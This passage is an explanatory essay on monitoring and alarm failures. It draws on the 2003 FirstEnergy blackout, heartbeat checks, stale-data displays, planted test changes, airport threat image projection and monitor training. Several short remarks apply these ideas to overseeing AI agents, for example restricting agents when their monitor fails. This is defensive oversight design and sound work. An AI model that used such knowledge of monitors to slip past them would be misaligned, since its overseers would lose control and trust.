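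| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips | Does not know |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its checks show every program running | Still has no alarms |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the 14:27 trip | Replies that it has no alarm and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line hits a tree and trips | Does not know |
| 15:35 to 15:36 | A power plant, another control centre and the regional coordinator report trouble | Suspects a problem on someone else's system |
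| 15:42 | The line shared with AEP has just tripped for good | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | Another major line trips and the blackout begins to spread | Too late to stop it |

No one in the control room clearly recognised the computer problem for 88 minutes. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it later. During those 88 minutes, the operators checked what callers told them against screens that showed no new alarms. When AEP first called, the line had already reconnected, so its current status would have looked normal. But the computer log should have contained an entry for the trip, and its absence was evidence that the log had stopped.

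FirstEnergy had no alarm that would go off if its alarm software failed. Investigators later calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. A warning might not have led the operators to do that, since they had no simulator training for emergencies.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This distinction is useful because software will sometimes stall whatever anyone does, but FirstEnergy could have decided beforehand how its operators would find out when it did.

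### Making a monitoring failure visible

The simplest safeguard is a heartbeat, but it has to show that the alarms work, not just that the computer is on. At 15:08 FirstEnergy's IT staff had confirmation that every program was running, but the alarm software was still frozen. In a better check, a test device reports a nonexistent fault once a minute, and a separate program confirms that the alarm reaches the operators' console. If FirstEnergy had used this check and allowed two and a half minutes before sounding a warning, the operators would have known by about 14:17 that the alarms had failed, some 48 minutes before the first major line tripped. For the same reason, Gosmar and colleagues recommend that an AI agent's heartbeats come from its main work loop rather than a separate process.

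Waiting for a second missed heartbeat before raising an alarm prevents many false alarms. Suppose a component sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. Alarming on every missed heartbeat would cause about nine false alarms a day, while waiting for two in a row would cause about one every four months. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than that, but the benefit is usually worth the extra ten-second delay.

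NERC's standard *TOP-010-1* now requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs (timers that sound unless something keeps resetting them) as examples. NERC dropped the word "independent" from a draft, so the monitor may be part of the same system, provided it does not fail along with the alarm processor.

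A separate computer makes that condition much easier to meet. Suppose the alarm system and its monitor are each down for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both are down for one hour in a million. If half of the alarm system's failures also stop the monitor, both are down for about one hour in 2,000, or 500 times as often. At FirstEnergy, the control system automatically moved the stalled alarm software to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

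The warning also needs its own route to the operators. FirstEnergy's servers sent pages when they failed, but only to the IT staff, who did not know that the operators had lost their alarms. A warning light and sounder in the control room, with their own power and network connection, would have reached the operators, who needed to change what they were doing.

A missed heartbeat does not show which end has failed. If two control centres lose contact, each may treat the other as down and take over, a problem engineers call "split brain". PJM (2025), which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, summarises a case in which control centres lost contact and companies lost monitoring and control. The lessons it lists include robust heartbeats and additional nodes to avoid a split brain. With three nodes, the two that can still reach each other can outvote the third.

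A display should have a distinct mark for old data. When FirstEnergy's servers stopped, some of its paper chart recorders kept running and drew straight lines at the last value received. There is no sign that anyone noticed. A steady measurement also produces a straight line, so software should judge whether a reading is current by the time of its last update, not by whether its value changes. NERC lists readings that have not updated within a set time among the data problems operators should be able to see, for instance through a colour code. If a reading normally arrives every four seconds, the display could turn it grey after ten and show its age.

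A recent timestamp can still mislead operators. NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes a company whose software calculated what would happen if a given line or generator failed. Half of its lists of possible failures were switched off, but operators still saw a valid time for a related calculation. A line such as "6 of 12 lists checked" would have shown them that half the lists were being skipped.

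With these checks in place, a display can treat silence as unknown until a check shows that it is normal. An empty alarm list could show "no alarms, last check passed at 14:13" and change to "alarm status unknown" when a check fails. Operators then need a procedure for the unknown state. At FirstEnergy, the procedure might have been to go through the displays by hand, call the neighbouring companies and send staff to the substations. When a monitor for AI agents fails, Gosmar and colleagues suggest restricting the agents it was watching until it recovers.

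The procedure should also apply when a credible outsider contradicts the display. The company with the missing lists discovered they were missing because its regional coordinator called about a particular result and the staff looked into it. FirstEnergy's operators received several such calls but trusted their screens.

### Planting changes during ordinary work

A heartbeat shows that an alarm can reach the console, but not that anyone will respond. To test that, someone has to deliberately make a change during operators' normal work and record what they do. The false mode names in the Boeing 747-400 simulator study were changes of this kind.

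The tester should trigger the state change at its source. Displaying "DR" (dead reckoning) on the Royal Majesty's receiver screen would have tested only whether the officers read it. Unplugging the antenna cable in open sea, with the second receiver working and the master informed, would also have revealed that nobody had connected the external alarm and that the autopilot ignored the receiver's mark for invalid data.

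Testing on the working system also helps. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes antivirus software that made a control room's servers unresponsive. Earlier tests had missed the flaw because the test servers carried a different workload. But some changes are too dangerous to make on a working system. Cancelling altitude hold to see whether pilots notice, for example, should be done in a simulator, not on a passenger flight. For AI agents, a tester can remove a restriction while the agent works on a copy of the data.

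Before the test, the tester should write down what counts as a correct response and how soon it must come, because otherwise they might later give credit to an operator who only seemed uneasy. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) did this for simulator scenarios in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, choosing pilot actions and aircraft states that would show whether pilots were monitoring effectively. One supervisor should know about the planted change and be able to end it at once.

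Suppose a company plants 30 changes, each of which calls for action within ten minutes, and gets these invented results.

| Stage reached | Changes |
|---|---|
| Tester made the change | 30 |
| Alarm sounded | 28 |
| Operator noticed it | 26 |
| Operator could say what had changed and what the system would do next | 21 |
| Operator took the right action within ten minutes | 18 |

The company estimates that operators deal with 60% of such changes in time, though with only 30 trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The largest loss was five changes that operators noticed but did not understand, so a clearer message would probably help more than a louder sound. The tester should ask operators what they understood only after they have acted or the time is up, because the question could alert them.

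The share of changes handled before the deadline is a better measure than average response time. If the 18 successful operators took four minutes on average, reporting only that average would leave out the 12 changes that nobody dealt with in time.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose operators catch all 30 planted changes. If their true miss rate is m and each change is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. With a true miss rate of 10%, operators would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of catching all 30, so a perfect score would be unlikely but not impossible.

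The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate m that would produce a perfect score in n trials 5% of the time. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 trials. A good approximation is 3/n.

| Planted changes | Misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

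These limits apply only if the trials are independent, which they are not when the same few people are tested repeatedly. Suppose one operator in ten misunderstands a label and misses the change every time, while the others always catch it. If the company tests three operators ten times each, the chance of a perfect score is 0.9^3, or 73%. If it tests 30 operators once each, the chance is 4%. Testing more people is therefore usually more useful than testing each person more times.

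### Why frequent tests flatter people

If testers planted several changes every shift to reach 299 trials easily, operators would soon start to expect them and, because of the low-prevalence effect, miss a smaller share than they do when such changes are rare. In the laboratory search by Wolfe and colleagues, a test with common targets would have understated the misses for rare ones by a factor of four.

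Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots the threat and presses a button, the machine shows that it was artificial. It also shows screeners when they have missed one. Supervisors can measure the detection rate during ordinary work, and screeners get practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

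Wolfe and colleagues also tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners in a 2013 study. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. During the block with many threats, they were told whether each answer was right, and afterward they did better in a final block with few threats than they had at the start. So a burst of tests can improve operators' performance for a while, as well as produce a score that overstates how well they normally perform.

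The measured rate may be a fair guide to how often screeners would catch a real bomb, as long as the projections continue. If the machine adds a threat to one bag in 100, screeners expect to see threats fairly often, including when a real bomb arrives. If the airport runs the projections for only one week a year, screeners will probably do worse during the other 51.

A good score also measures only how well screeners read images, and only for threats in the software's library, which they may learn to recognise. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result cannot be compared directly with a detection rate for X-ray images, but it does show why a few full-scale tests are needed as well as many small ones. Screeners who see hundreds of artificial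 threats may also assume that a real one is artificial, so the procedure should require them to respond to every apparent threat in the same way until the machine confirms that it was projected.

For a monitoring display, the best compromise is to keep planting changes permanently, but rarely, at irregular times and across many people. The company with 200 agents and 40 task owners could give each owner one planted change a quarter, or 160 a year in total. If the owners caught them all, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2%, though the same 40 people would have supplied every result. Planted changes would make up only about one in 15 of the alarms each owner receives.

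The company should report each owner's first planted change separately. In the pooled flight simulator studies, pilots missed events outside the window about twice as often when the event was their first surprise. The first trial is therefore the closest to a real emergency, and it can be run only once per person.

### Keeping the alarms in order

Alarms get worse over time as equipment changes, operators silence nuisance alarms, and people change thresholds for reasons no one remembers a year later. A monthly review can catch much of this if the system records every alarm, the response to it and every change to the alarm settings.

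| What the record shows | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds often but seldom leads to action | The trigger is too broad, or operators already know | Add conditions, or move it to a list |
| Operators silence it within a second or two | They are responding out of habit | Ask for a response that depends on the content |
| Operators act only after a second alarm or a phone call | The message is unclear or goes to the wrong person | Reword it or send it elsewhere |
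| It has not sounded for a year | The condition is rare, or the alarm is broken | Plant the change and see |
| Its threshold differs from the approved value | Somebody adjusted it and did not restore it | Restore it, or approve the new value |

The review should also check the total alarm load against its limits, but an alarm that has rarely been useful is not always worth deleting. If an alarm has sounded 100 times without needing action, the same rule of three implies that up to about 3% of future soundings could still need it. That rate may be negligible for an alarm about a late report but unacceptable for one about a gas valve left open.

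Operators sometimes need to silence an alarm, and letting them do so openly is better than having them set its threshold to zero. The silence should end automatically, no later than the end of the shift or of the condition that prompted it. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm, for example, could have reset to 3 metres when the ship left port. A permanent change to a threshold should require approval from the person responsible for the hazard and from a second person who understands the alarm, and the old value and the reason for the change should be recorded.

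Controlling access to the live system matters as much as approving changes to it. At the company that lost half of its failure lists, an engineer running a study did not realise that one of his windows had opened in the live system. The software would have warned him if a colleague had locked the live system, but nobody had, and there was no alarm for disabled lists. The company then told its support staff to keep the live system locked. NERC also suggests coloured borders to distinguish the study and live environments, and ideally read-only access for studies. Read-only access is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to lock the system or noticing a colour.

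Maintenance of other equipment can also disable monitoring. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* mentions a 2025 case in which staff replaced a failed GPS clock and an incorrect time setting caused a control room to lose monitoring and control. After any such work, someone should send a dummy alarm through the whole chain and repeat a few planted changes.

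A change to the dashboard is also a state change and belongs in the inventory. If an update turns an alarm into a list entry, operators who don't know about the change will assume that silence means nothing is wrong. The dashboard should show a notice of what now looks or sounds different until each operator has opened it, and operators should go through the notice together at handover. When another AI model monitors the agents, replacing that model should prompt the same kind of notice and new tests, even if the screen looks identical.

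### Whether training improves monitoring

If planted changes show that operators miss too much, training is an obvious remedy. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed training research from aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport. They regard monitoring as making sense of a situation, not just scanning the instruments in a set pattern. Pilots work out what they most need to know next, look for it, compare it with what they expected and decide whether to act. Mumaw and colleagues propose teaching this in four steps: concepts, briefing, simulation and debriefing.

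Billman and colleagues tested a short course based on this idea. Nineteen first officers from a major US airline, all current on the Boeing 737, flew simulator scenarios before and after a one-hour training session. The scenarios contained matched pairs of problems, and the researchers varied the order so that an easier set would not always come after the training. They found "modest but significant improvements in monitoring".

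The design makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the course. Every pilot took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The first flight gave the pilots practice in the simulator and probably taught them to expect trouble in the second, which would improve their scores for the same reason that frequent tests do. The pilots were also volunteers, mostly in their first few years at the airline, because the researchers chose to recruit newer pilots, who they thought were more likely to benefit. The experiment did not test whether the improvement lasted for months.

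A company could learn more by training half its operators first and planting the same changes for both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of changes handled in time, it would need about 80 independent trials in each half. Few control rooms have that many operators, so several would have to pool their results. An hour of training is short enough to try before such evidence exists, but a designer should not leave out an alarm because operators have had the training.
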